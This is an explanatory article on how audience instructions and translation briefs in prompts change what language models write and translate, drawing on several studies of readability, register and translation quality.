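# Prompt sensitivity and audience instructions: how asking for a primary-school reader changes what language models write and translate

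## What an audience instruction does to a model's output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. A user types a request (the prompt), and the model continues it with, for example, an answer, a summary or a translation. An audience instruction is the part of the prompt that specifies who will read the result, such as a child aged eight, a learner of English or a room of cardiologists. Teachers, translators and publishers of patient leaflets write such instructions because they have to convey the same facts to readers of very different ability. These few words change the output's vocabulary and sentence length. They can also change its tone, and sometimes they cause the model to leave out facts.

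Earlier machine translation systems had nothing equivalent. They returned one translation for each sentence, whoever was going to read it.

### How naming a reader changes the text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If c stands for the prompt and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the output, the probability of a whole output is a product:

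P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model conditions every token it generates on the prompt, so an audience instruction can affect the whole output, including the choice of words and examples.

Suppose a model has written "A heart attack happens when a", and the two leading candidates for the next token are "coronary" and "blood". With no audience in the prompt, their scores might be 4 and 2 (all scores here are invented). The standard conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "coronary" a probability of 88% if all other tokens are ignored. If "for a kindergartener" is added to the prompt, the scores might become 1 and 4, which gives "blood" 95%. Once the model has picked "blood", that word becomes part of the context and makes "vessel" likely. Plain openings make plain continuations more probable,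 so a small change at the start can affect a whole paragraph.

The scores come from training. A model first learns to predict a large collection of text, in which words like "kindergarten" tend to occur near short sentences and everyday nouns. Further training on instructions and good responses then teaches it to treat a phrase such as "for a kindergartener" as a request. The basic procedure doesn't count syllables or look up a school grade, so an audience instruction makes easy words more likely but doesn't rule out hard ones. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer and can use it to check a draft, but they generate that reasoning through the same token-by-token process.

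Chance also affects the output, because most systems draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. In the example without an audience, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "coronary" from 88% to 98%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 73%. At zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, although hosted services can still return slightly different texts because of rounding in their parallel arithmetic. If someone compares two prompts using only one output from each, any difference may be due to chance.

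An audience instruction can go in the user prompt, which the user types, or in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before any user message. The publisher of a children's encyclopedia might write "All readers are between seven and nine" once in the system prompt, and the instruction would then apply to every article a user asks for. The software joins both prompts into a single sequence, with markers to show which is which, and developers train their models to give the system prompt priority. This priority is a learned tendency, so anyone who sells a product that relies on it has to allow for cases where the model doesn't put the system prompt first.

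### Steering and prompt sensitivity

Steering is a change in output that the prompt's writer asked for, such as shorter sentences for an eight-year-old reader. Prompt sensitivity is a change caused by rewording the prompt without changing the request. For example, "Write for a child aged eight" and "Your reader is an eight-year-old" are two wordings of the same request. If one yields sentences of nine words and the other sentences of fourteen, and the gap persists over many outputs, the model is sensitive to wording that should not matter.

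In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between answers that shift in the direction of the prompt and answers that merely vary. They gave three small open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each model, they changed only the prompt and kept the sentence pairs and the method of picking tokens fixed. One version of the prompt was neutral, and the others emphasised support, contradiction or uncertainty.

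With the contradiction prompt, the model Qwen3-4B identified 97.0% of the true contradictions, up from 80.7% with the neutral prompt, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. With the uncertainty prompt, it identified more of the pairs that were neither supported nor contradicted (97.0%, up from 89.2%), but its overall accuracy fell from 85.8% to 75.4%. The prompt that stressed support substantially changed the output of another model, Mistral-7B, but not in the intended direction. Mistral-7B found slightly fewer of the supported pairs than before, and its already poor detection of contradictions dropped from 18.7% to 5.4%.

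Kim and colleagues used classification tasks and did not test audience instructions. They used a small set of hand-written prompts, and they acknowledge that only families of paraphrases could separate the effect of a request from the effect of its wording. Their experiment does show why a change in output is a poor test of an instruction. The writer has to ask whether the output changed in the way requested and what else changed with it. Rewording tests address the first question and need their own method.

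### One passage on heart attacks, five prompts

An early demonstration of audience instructions in translation comes from a post in the *Generative AI* blog series by the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world. The post dates from about June 2023, when ChatGPT was about seven months old. ChatGPT 3.5 probably produced the outputs, since the GDELT Project had used it in a test a month earlier. The model used is several generations behind current systems.

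The project first had ChatGPT write a short, highly technical passage in Spanish about myocardial infarction for medical professionals. It then asked for five English translations: a plain one, one for Twitter, one in simple English for non-native speakers, one in "simple third-grade English" and one that "a kindergartener could understand". American third-graders are eight or nine years old, and kindergarteners are five or six. The Twitter version repeated the plain translation word for word and added three hashtags, while the other three versions differed much more from the plain one.

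| Content of the Spanish passage | Plain | Non-native readers | Third grade | Kindergarten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition | myocardial infarction | myocardial infarction | heart attack | heart attack |
| The cause | occlusion of a coronary artery | coronary artery gets blocked | blood vessel in the heart gets blocked | blood vessel in the heart gets blocked |
| Loss of blood supply | ischemia | lack of blood flow | blood stops flowing | absent |
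| Death of heart cells | necrosis | cell death | muscle cells die | "hurts the heart" |
| Prompt diagnosis | timely | quickly | quickly | absent |
| Tests | ECG, biomarkers, imaging modalities | ECG, biomarkers, imaging | ECG, biomarkers, special pictures | ECG, biomarkers, pictures |
| Main treatment | early reperfusion therapy | early reperfusion treatment | treatment that opens the vessel | special medicine and treatments |

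Most of the changes are ones the instruction asked for. Everyday words replace Latin and Greek terms as the intended reader gets younger, and the tone shifts too. In the kindergarten version, doctors "make the heart feel better". Other changes go beyond the request. The kindergarten text loses the urgency altogether, although speed matters more than almost anything else in treating a heart attack. The third-grade text keeps the quick diagnosis but no longer describes the treatment as early.

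Two terms, "ECG" (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and "biomarkers" (here, substances in the blood that reveal damage to the heart), stayed in every version, though they are as hard for a five-year-old to understand as "ischemia", which the model removed. The GDELT Project attributed this to language models encoding correlations between words without understanding concepts, and said ChatGPT had probably seen too few examples of such terms explained to small children. It said a human translator would have invented a metaphor. It took the same view in a companion post, after ChatGPT translated the name of the rock band the Eagles into Estonian as a bird.

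That is one interpretation, and it rests on one output per prompt, which cannot settle the matter. The same outputs contain a fair amount of evidence against its stronger form, since the model replaced "imaging modalities" with "special pictures of the heart". It may have kept "ECG" and "biomarkers" because the prompt asked for a translation, and names of tests look like terms a translator should keep. Generating text token by token does not prevent a model from writing a phrase like "a machine that draws your heartbeat as a wavy line". A narrower, practical lesson has held up better, which is that a text can become much simpler overall and still contain a word its reader can't get past.

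A smaller example from the same post shows that an instruction may not change the output. Asked to put "The Eagles released a new song yesterday" into formal Spanish, ChatGPT returned exactly the sentence it had given for plain "Spanish", because its default was already formal enough. Asked for slang, it called the song a "temazo", roughly a banger. Judging the effect of an audience instruction therefore requires comparing the output with and without it.

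### Putting a number on the difference

A readability formula estimates the reading level of a text, often as a school grade, from features that a computer can count. The most familiar is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and his team developed for the US Navy in 1975:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result corresponds to a year of American schooling, so 3 means third grade and anything above 12 means university. Longer sentences and longer words raise it.

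Take the first sentence of the plain translation. It begins "Myocardial infarction occurs due to the occlusion of a coronary artery" and ends with the clause "causing ischemia and myocardial cell necrosis". Without the abbreviation "(MI)", which follows the second word in the original, it has 17 words and about 41 syllables:

0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × (41 ÷ 17) − 15.59 = 6.63 + 28.46 − 15.59 ≈ 19.5

The kindergarten version starts "A heart attack is when a blood vessel in the heart gets blocked", to which the model added "and hurts the heart". This also makes 17 words, but only 19 syllables:

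0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × (19 ÷ 17) − 15.59 = 6.63 + 13.19 − 15.59 ≈ 4.2

The sentences are equally long, so the entire drop of 15 grades comes from shorter words. The same hand count for the other versions, with "ECG" as three syllables, gives less clear-cut results.

| Version | Words in first sentence | Syllables in first sentence | Grade, first sentence | Grade, whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
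| Plain | 17 | 41 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Non-native readers | 21 | 35 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Third grade | 27 | 33 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Kindergarten | 17 | 19 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Every step down in audience lowered the grade, but the text for third-graders still scores at a tenth-grade level. Three sentences are a small sample for any formula, and larger tests are needed to show how well models hit a stated reading level. In this case, the high score comes from sentence length. ChatGPT replaced the long words with short ones but put them in a 27-word sentence. Splitting it after "blocked" and starting the next sentence with "This" lowers the grade for those 27 words from 9.4 to 4.1, with the vocabulary essentially unchanged.

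The ease of that repair is also a reason for caution, because the formula ignores meaning. Replacing "blocked" with "cleaned" makes the kindergarten sentence false but leaves its score at 4.2, and shuffling the words into nonsense doesn't change the score either. The formula also ignores how familiar words are, so it treats "watermelon" and "ischemia" as equally hard because both have four syllables, and "ECG" as no harder than "medicine". It leaves out layout and differences between readers, such as what a child already knows about hearts. Its weights are designed for English, so a grade computed on a Spanish or German translation would mean little.

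Other formulas fill some of the gaps. The Dale-Chall score checks each word against a list of about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders reliably understood, so it would probably flag "biomarkers". SMOG, common in health publishing, counts words with three or more syllables. None of them tests whether a statement is true or whether anyone has understood it.

Readability formulas are still good at detecting a shift across many texts. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, both since superseded, write short speeches in which a physician tells a patient about a diagnosis. Their 156 prompts varied the patient's age, gender, region, education and illness. No prompt asked for easy language, but both models wrote more simply for less educated patients. Claude's average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from about 6.8 for patients with a high-school diploma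 or less to about 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Describing the patient was enough to change the reading level, though education may not explain the whole gap. The study assigned children only the lowest education level, so they make up 12 of the 60 prompts in that group, and speeches to under-18s had the lowest grades of any age group.

Across the readability formulas, the speeches still averaged roughly a ninth- to thirteenth-grade reading level, while major American health bodies recommend sixth grade or below for patient materials. Tone seems to have changed along with difficulty, since speeches to patients with medical training scored lower for emotional warmth. But those scores came from two LLM judges (language models used to score another model's output) whose scores agreed poorly. Yao and colleagues treat readability only as a proxy for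 whether a patient would understand.

School grades suit people reading in their first language. For learners of a foreign language, the usual scale is the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001. It defines six levels, A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, by what a learner can do. At A1 a reader can understand familiar everyday phrases, at B1 the main points of clear text on familiar subjects, and at C2 practically anything.

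These levels have no fixed equivalents in school grades, because adult language learners and children need different things. An adult at A2 may need short sentences and common words, but not a childlike explanation in which the heart feels better. The wording in the GDELT example, "Simple English for non-native English speakers", doesn't specify a level, and ChatGPT's answer kept "myocardial infarction" and "reperfusion". A Spanish-speaking nurse might find "myocardial infarction" easier than "heart attack", since the Spanish term is "infarto de miocardio". A beginner from Hanoi with no medical training would not understand "myocardial infarction" or "reperfusion".

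## Writing the brief for a translation

French has two words for "you" where English has one, so a translator could render "I am glad that you agree" as "Je suis content que tu sois d'accord" to a friend, or "Je suis heureux que vous soyez d'accord" to a customer. If the speaker is a woman, "content" becomes "contente" and "heureux" becomes "heureuse". All of these are accurate, but the English sentence doesn't show which one is right, so a model given only that sentence has to guess. Choosing between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" is a similar problem, because it depends on facts about the reader that the source text doesn't contain.

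### Skopos theory and the translation brief

For a long time translation scholars judged a translation by its equivalence to the source text. In 1984 Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer set out a different standard, skopos theory, named after the Greek word for aim. Under this theory, a good translation does its intended job for its intended readers, so one source text can have several very different good translations.

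Nord (2006), in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, gives an example from a hotel list for visitors to Bremen. The German text opens with a proverb about making one's bed and sleeping well, meant to put visitors in a good mood. The English version uses the nearest English proverb, "As you make your bed so you must lie on it", which people say to someone who has only themselves to blame. This keeps close to the German wording but loses the friendly welcome. Nord suggests replacing the proverb with a phrase about a good night's rest after a long walk through the city.

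Some purposes require a translation to stay close to the source. When a Brazilian student applies to a German university, the translator of the school report leaves the Brazilian marks as they are and explains the marking system in an annex. Nord calls this a documentary translation, because it informs readers about a text that belongs to another culture. A patient leaflet needs an instrumental translation, Nord's term for one that has to serve its new readers directly.

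Translators apply skopos theory through the translation brief, in which the client states the translation's purpose, readers and setting. The translator works out from the brief what the readers need and chooses a strategy to suit them, so the client doesn't have to dictate one. Nord (1997), in *Defining translation functions*, presents this as an aim for training translators and concedes that much practice falls short of it.

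Translation companies often call the brief a specification. Kayano and Sugawara (2025) used industry standards to list its parts in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*. They treat purpose, audience and style (including register and tone) as essential for every job. Terminology, legal requirements, cultural adaptation, length and regional variants depend on the project.

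A prompt can give a model the same information, and some things a human translator wouldn't need. The table gives an example of each element for a Spanish hospital leaflet about heart attacks that is to be translated into English.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The leaflet should get people to call an ambulance at the first signs. |
| Reader | Adults without medical training, many of whom learned English late. |
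| Setting | Nurses hand it to patients who are going home. |
| Tone | Calm and direct. |
| Role | You are an experienced medical translator. |
| Examples | Sentences from earlier leaflets with approved translations. |
| Surrounding text | The full leaflet, if the job is to translate one paragraph of it. |

A brief can also contain a glossary or a target school grade. The evidence for the elements in the table is uneven, mostly because researchers have tended to test them together.

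### How much a brief changes

In June 2026 a team at the University of Melbourne published the first large test of such briefs. The main experiment used 504 English sentences from eight kinds of text, including conversation, social media posts, stories and how-to guides. For each sentence, Google's Gemini used notes on where the sentence came from to draft a brief of one to three sentences giving the setting, the readers and the tone. The team then edited the drafts. The models translated every sentence into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, once with its brief and once without.

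Gemini was also the LLM judge. It received the English sentence, the brief and one translation, and gave two scores from 0 to 100. The translation rating covers meaning and errors, with 0 for no meaning preserved, 66 for most of the meaning preserved and 100 for a perfect translation. Adaptedness measures how well the translation suits the tone and context in the brief, with 0 for not adapted, 66 for mostly adapted and 100 for perfectly adapted. In a chat between friends, "Je suis heureux que vous soyez d'accord" could get a high translation rating and a low adaptedness score.

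The table gives averages over the five languages. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts inside a model. Gemma is Google's family of downloadable models.

| Model | Adaptedness, no brief | Adaptedness, brief | Rating, no brief | Rating, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
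| Gemma 4 31B | 87.2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 97.3 |

For the three Gemma models with 12B parameters or more, adding a brief raised adaptedness by 10.2 points on average, more than switching to a bigger model would have. Gemma 3 12B with a brief scored about the same on adaptedness as OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 without one, although GPT-5.4 had a far higher translation rating.

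The gain comes partly from the design, because the judge scored the unbriefed translations against a brief that the model had never seen. This fairly represents a client who knows who the readers are but doesn't mention them. However, the size of the gain depends on how much the brief adds to what the sentence already shows.

The evidence for the rise in translation rating is weaker. When the team hid the brief from the judge and asked only for a translation rating, the briefed translations by Gemma 3 27B scored lower than the unbriefed ones, by 2.3 points in French and 3.4 in Khmer. A judge that isn't told two speakers are friends may mark a casual phrase as an error. Some of the lost points could also reflect real departures from the source, and no human graded translations under the same restriction. Adaptedness still rose when the team hid the English sentence instead, by 12.7 and 7.2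 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that briefs make translations more suitable, but weak evidence that they make them more accurate.

One native speaker per language also scored 160 translations. The correlation between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.73 for Khmer to 0.87 for French on translation rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. On adaptedness it dropped to 0.54 for Khmer and 0.57 for Ukrainian, so the figures for those two languages are less reliable. Google built the drafting model, the judge and the Gemma translators, so they may share biases. But the gain was about as large for two models from other companies, GPT-5.4 (10.4 points) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B (9.7 points).

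### Where a brief helps little, and where it does damage

The effect of a brief depends heavily on the kind of text. In a second experiment, on 997 passages and three languages, a brief raised Gemma 3 27B's adaptedness by 17.9 points on social media and speech, 9.2 on literary text and 0.3 on news. This is probably because models are trained mostly on written prose and default to its register, which already suits a news article but not a text message.

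The team tested this explanation on another dataset, in which annotators had marked the formal and informal wordings of each sentence. Without a brief, Gemma 3 27B chose the formal German wording in 78.0% of the call-centre sentences that showed a choice, but in only 10.6% of those from casual chat. So the model already adjusts its register to the content, but its default still differs between languages. Across seven languages, the more often it chose formal wording in casual chat, the less well its unbriefed translations of social media suited their purpose (a rank correlation of −0.96). For news, the correlation was close to zero. Seven languages are a small sample, but the pattern is the one the explanation predicts.

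Languages with elaborate grammatical politeness gained the most. When the team extended the test to more than 50 languages, adaptedness rose by 20 to 28 points in languages such as Arabic and Japanese, and by 13 to 16 in French, Italian and Dutch. All the source texts were in English, which has few grammatical markers of politeness. A Japanese source contains more information about who is talking to whom, so a brief might add less.

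The brief harmed the translations of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. The judge flagged an output as a critical failure if it was in the wrong language or wasn't a translation of the sentence. The brief raised the model's critical failure rate from 7.0% to 45.5% in Javanese and from 2.6% to 16.5% in Ukrainian. The Javanese translations that didn't fail scored 14.7 points higher for adaptation than without the brief, so the model could follow the brief and could write Javanese, but it often didn't do both at once. The brief also did harm in French, a well-resourced language, where it lowered the model's average translation rating by 57.6 points in the second experiment.

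Small size alone doesn't explain the failures, since Qwen3.5 4B had none on Indonesian with a brief. Models of this size are attractive because they run on a laptop or phone, but anyone using one should check a sample in each language before adding a brief to every request. A short round of extra training on translations the 27B model wrote with a brief cut Gemma's Javanese failures to 4.0%.

### Examples, surrounding text and self-written briefs

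The Melbourne team used few-shot prompting, which means including a few solved examples in the prompt. For each source sentence, they retrieved five sentences with similar meanings and added them with their translations. They also tried including the paragraph around the sentence and asking the model to translate either only the marked sentence or the whole paragraph as a numbered list.

| Added to the prompt | Adaptedness, Gemma 3 27B | Adaptedness, Gemma 4 31B | Rating, Gemma 3 27B | Rating, Gemma 4 31B |
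|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five similar examples | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Paragraph, one sentence marked | −2.3 | +0.9 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Paragraph as a numbered list | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Brief written by the model itself | +6.5 | +8.2 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| Edited brief | +9.1 | +10.2 | +2.0 | +3.6 |

Examples helped a little. The team chose them for similar meaning, so an example may match the subject but come from a quite different setting. Examples chosen for their tone, such as earlier leaflets by the same publisher, might work better, but the team didn't test any.

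The weak results for surrounding text are more surprising, because a paragraph usually shows whether two people are friends. The team read Gemma 4's written-out reasoning and found that the model tended to write a draft immediately and then weigh single words, without first considering the audience. GPT-5.4 gained more from the paragraph, about 3 points of adaptedness, but still far less than from a brief.

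To produce a self-written brief, the model first reads the paragraph and writes a short description of the setting, audience and tone. It then translates the sentence with that brief in the prompt. This recovered 71% of the edited brief's adaptedness gain for Gemma 3 27B and 80% for Gemma 4 31B. On the longer documents of the second experiment, adding the raw document around a marked sentence lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 10.6 points, while a self-written brief from the same document recovered 74% of the gain.

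Briefs written by the model itself helped less than the raw context in a test of grammatical gender, where each sentence mentions a person whose gender appears only in the sentence before. Gemma 3 27B used the correct gender in 47.0% of cases with no context, 60.7% with its own brief, 67.5% with the raw context and 72.9% with a brief that stated the gender. The model had to summarise setting, audience and tone, and such a summary can easily leave out that a doctor is a woman. For a long document, it is worth reading the model's brief before the translation starts and adding any facts about people that it missed.

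### Describing the situation or ordering a tone

A client can write "This is a conversation between two female friends" or "Use casual, colloquial language". The model has to work out the tone from the first, as a human translator would, while the second states it directly. The team split its briefs into these two components and gave Gemma 3 27B one at a time. The table shows how much of the full brief's gain in adaptedness each component achieved alone.

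| Language | Description of the situation | Direct order |
|---|---|---|
| French | 69% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 86% | 82% |
| Ukrainian | 76% | 61% |
| Khmer | 46% | 51% |
| Javanese | 42% | 79% |

In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, a description did slightly or clearly better than an order. In Javanese, where the model is weaker, the order helped almost twice as much as the description. The full brief, which includes both, did better than either alone in every language, so there is little reason to use only one.

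Describing a situation can also fail to produce the intended register. To get formal translations without using the word "formal", the team described a public discussion forum where two people have just met. The model's German was formal in 100.0% of cases when it was directly instructed to use a formal register, but in only 7.4% with the forum description. With the same description, the share was about 2% in Spanish and Italian, 89.8% in Hindi and 72.3% in Japanese. The model had followed a different custom for each language, plausibly the right one, since Germans usually address strangers online as "du". When the team changed the scene to a professional conference, the formal share rose to between 77.5% and 100.0%, depending on the language. A publisher that only describes the situation can expect each translation to follow local custom, so it has to ask for formal address if it wants that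 in every language.

### What human evaluators found

Experiments with human evaluators are much smaller, but they avoid the risk that a grading model's own preferences affect the scores. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2, since superseded, translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese. They wrote four prompts, each in Chinese, Spanish and English, which gave 48 translations.

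The bare prompt only asked for a translation. The role prompt told the model to act as an expert news translator and asked for accurate, fluent and stylistically appropriate Chinese. The context prompt described the editorial and its background. The brief combined the role and context with an audience (Chinese readers interested in international current affairs) and a purpose (to convey the author's opinion and arguments accurately). Two professional translators marked the errors and settled disagreements by discussion. Each translation started at 10 points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one.

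| Prompt | Human score | Awkward phrases | Unidiomatic phrases | Mistranslations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 7.84 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 48.80 |
| Context | 8.30 | 22 | 41 | 3 | 48.37 |
| Role | 8.35 | 29 | 40 | 3 | 48.28 |
| Brief | 8.66 | 19 | 40 | 3 | 46.59 |

The error counts are totals over twelve translations per prompt. BLEU, an automatic score for similarity to a human reference translation, ranks the four prompts in the opposite order from the human evaluators.

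Translations made with the brief scored higher than those made with the bare prompt in all twelve comparisons. The comparisons reuse the same four editorials, however, so the statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence. Major style errors fell from 2.0 per translation to 0.5 and awkward phrases halved, but the number of unidiomatic phrases didn't change. Apparently, the brief helped GPT-5.2 match the register of a Chinese editorial but didn't make its Chinese sound more native.

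The bare prompt produced no mistranslations in 12 translations, and the three richer prompts produced nine in 36. Nine errors are too few to show that richer prompts cause mistranslation, but they matter when interpreting the score, because it lets several small improvements in style outweigh a mistranslated sentence. That trade-off may be sensible for an editorial, but it could be dangerous in a leaflet about heart attacks.

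The language of the prompt hardly mattered. Spanish and English prompts averaged 8.33 and Chinese ones 8.20, and no difference was statistically significant. With a strong model and widely used languages, people can write the brief in whichever language they write best.

Two differences may explain why these results seem to clash with the Melbourne finding that news translations gain almost nothing from a brief. An editorial argues a case, and its tone is harder to get right than that of a plain report. Lai and Li also counted errors, while the Melbourne judge scored overall fit, and news translations made without a brief may already have scored close to the maximum.

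The investor material that Kayano and Sugawara studied depends even more on tone. They took statements of corporate philosophy from the reports of 33 large Japanese companies and compared five English versions of each: the company's own, Google Translate's, GPT-4o's with a bare prompt, GPT-4o's with a specification, and a Google translation that GPT-4o had revised to the same specification. The specification included the company's name, the kind of report, the readers (international investors), the purpose (to make the company more appealing to them) and an instruction not to add information.

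Two professional evaluators scored the translations for errors, with style errors weighted about twice as heavily as accuracy errors. One gave GPT-4o an error score of 1.04 with the bare prompt and 0.70 with the specification. The other found almost no difference, with scores of 1.28 and 1.29. Eighteen English-speaking readers, most with degrees in fields such as finance, then ranked the versions by appeal. They preferred the translations made with the specification to those made with the bare prompt, by a small but statistically significant margin. They liked the revised Google version best, though its lead over the direct translation with the specification could be due to chance.

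Those readers never saw the Japanese original, and GPT-4o revised Google's text without it. The ranking therefore measures appeal, which was the goal set in the specification, but not faithfulness. The companies' own translations came last with the professional evaluators and second to last with the readers. Kayano and Sugawara found grammatical slips and odd phrasing in several of them, so this result isn't evidence that models beat good human translators.

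An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (2024), Sui He had GPT-4 translate one popular science article about time travel into Chinese with four prompts. Lai and Li write that the basic prompt did better than the brief, but Kayano and Sugawara cite the experiment as evidence that contextual cues improve translation.

The grades support neither description very well. Four university lecturers marked the translations out of ten, and the basic prompt and the brief both averaged 4.5. One lecturer preferred the basic version, one preferred the brief, and two gave both the same mark. When the lecturers graded the article in ten segments, the brief scored slightly lower, with 51.50 points out of 100 against 52.50. It also had the lowest automatic scores, but none of the differences that He tested was statistically significant. He concluded that the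 basic prompt performed better, and Lai and Li's summary follows that conclusion, but the two were nearly tied. The basic prompt also stated that the translation was for professional use, so it already contained part of a brief.

The best of the four prompts told the model that it was a professional popular science translator. It averaged 5.75, compared with 7.5 for the published human translation. Lai and Li's role prompt produced a gain of about half a point. Together, these results suggest that it is worth adding a line to the prompt that gives the model a role. The evidence is limited, since the study by He used only one article and Lai and Li's role prompt also asked for good style.

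These experiments show that a brief which includes an audience tends to help. None of them changed only the audience in the prompt, so they can't show how much of the help comes from it.

### Why automatic metrics mark down adapted translations

Developers usually evaluate translation systems with automatic metrics because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Many of these metrics compare the output with one human translation, the reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and sequences of up to four words also occur in the reference. If the reference for "I am glad that you agree" is "Je suis heureux que vous soyez d'accord", two outputs compare with it as follows.

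| Output | Meaning | Words in the reference | Word pairs in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Je suis content que tu sois d'accord | I am glad that you agree (to a friend) | 4 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Je suis heureux que vous soyez en retard | I am glad that you are late | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 |

The correct, casual translation scores far worse than the wrong one. A brief that asks for a casual tone moves the output away from a formal reference, and BLEU penalizes that change as it would an error. This probably explains the reversed ranking in Lai and Li's experiment. In He's experiment, the BLEU scores were between 3.3 and 7.9 out of 100 because the published translation had omitted and rearranged much of the source text. With so little overlap, the scores are almost useless for judging which prompt was best.

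Newer metrics such as XCOMET don't rely on counting words. XCOMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to estimate a translation's quality from the source, the output and a reference. It can recognise synonyms, but its input doesn't include the brief. In the Melbourne experiment, the briefs lowered Gemma 3 27B's XCOMET scores in all five languages, by 0.014 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adaptedness rose. In informal text, the LLM judge preferred the briefed translation while XCOMET scored the unbriefed one higher in 21% to 50% of cases. In more formal text, this disagreement was closer to 10%.

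Removing the reference translation doesn't solve the problem. Kayano and Sugawara used COMETKiwi, which compares the output only with the source. It gave the highest score to Google Translate, which the readers had ranked last, and the lowest to the companies' own versions. One of these, from the airline ANA, keeps the Japanese expression "waku waku" and adds an explanation for foreign readers that it means joy and excitement. The explanation has no counterpart in the Japanese text, and Kayano and Sugawara suspect that such additions lowered the score.

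A person or model evaluating a translation should have the brief the translator was given. A reference-based metric is more reliable if the reference translator worked from the same brief, because differences from the reference are then more likely to be faults.

A higher score does not guarantee a better translation. When Gemma 3 4B was given briefs for Javanese translations, its XCOMET score rose from 0.625 to 0.707 even though nearly half of its outputs failed. The metric apparently did not detect that many of the outputs were in Indonesian.

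## Translating for a primary-school reader

A translation brief usually names a reader but not a measurable reading level, which schools often need. A pupil who has just moved from Honduras to Texas after years of missed school may be studying seventh-grade science but reading Spanish at a third-grade level. A Spanish translation as hard as the English textbook won't help that pupil much.

Walsh, Arenas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the "Triple Burden"*, tested whether language models can translate to a stated school grade level. They took 125 English science passages, three to twelve sentences long, from teaching materials for third grade through high school. They translated the passages into Spanish with two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with Aya 23 8B, a small open model from Cohere that they ran on a laptop.

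The team measured reading level with the Fernández-Huerta formula, a Spanish adaptation of the English Flesch Reading Ease score. A higher score means an easier text. They converted the scores to American school grades.

| School grade | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | above 100 |
| 4 | 90–100 |
| 5 | 80–89 |
| 6 | 70–79 |
| 7 and 8 | 60–69 |
| 9 and 10 | 50–59 |
| 11 and 12 | 30–49 |
| University | below 30 |

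### Asking once, then asking again

In the first phase, the prompt mentioned no grade, and a translation counted as a match if its score fell in the band for the English passage's own grade. In the second phase, the prompt stated a target grade. The team asked for most passages at several grades, working down to easier ones, which gave 608 translations per model. In the third phase, the team added a reviewing agent that scored each translation, sent back feedback such as "shorten sentences" and asked again until the score matched or the model had used five attempts.

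| Matches | Aya 23 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grade in the prompt | 20 of 125 (16.0%) | 15 of 125 (12.0%) | 13 of 125 (10.4%) |
| Grade in the prompt | 92 of 608 (15.1%) | 95 of 608 (15.6%) | 124 of 608 (20.4%) |
| Grade and retry loop | 233 of 608 (38.3%) | 408 of 608 (67.1%) | 495 of 608 (81.4%) |

Stating the grade in the prompt helped very little. The 608 translations cover only 125 passages, so a model that gave each passage the same Spanish translation regardless of grade could still match one target per passage, or 20.6% of the total, and no model beat that figure. Aya's match rate was slightly lower than when the prompt gave no grade, although the tasks differed between the two phases.

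The retry loop raised the match rate for all three models, but part of the gain comes from having more tries. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success as in the second phase, five attempts would produce matches in 68% of cases for Gemini, 57% for GPT-4o and 56% for Aya. Some targets are much harder than others, so retrying without feedback would do worse than these estimates. Gemini and GPT-4o did better than their estimates, which suggests that they used the feedback. Aya fell well short of its estimate, and there is little sign that the feedback helped it. The team didn't run the loop without feedback, which would have shown whether the feedback helped.

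The extra attempts also use tokens. The last two rows of this table show the total tokens a model used divided by the number of matches it produced.

| | Aya 23 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per translation, one attempt | 548 | 535 | 2,248 |
| Tokens per translation, retry loop | 8,612 | 6,332 | 6,582 |
| Average retries | 3.94 | 3.35 | 2.84 |
| Tokens per match, one attempt | about 3,600 | about 3,400 | about 11,000 |
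| Tokens per match, retry loop | about 22,500 | about 9,400 | about 8,100 |

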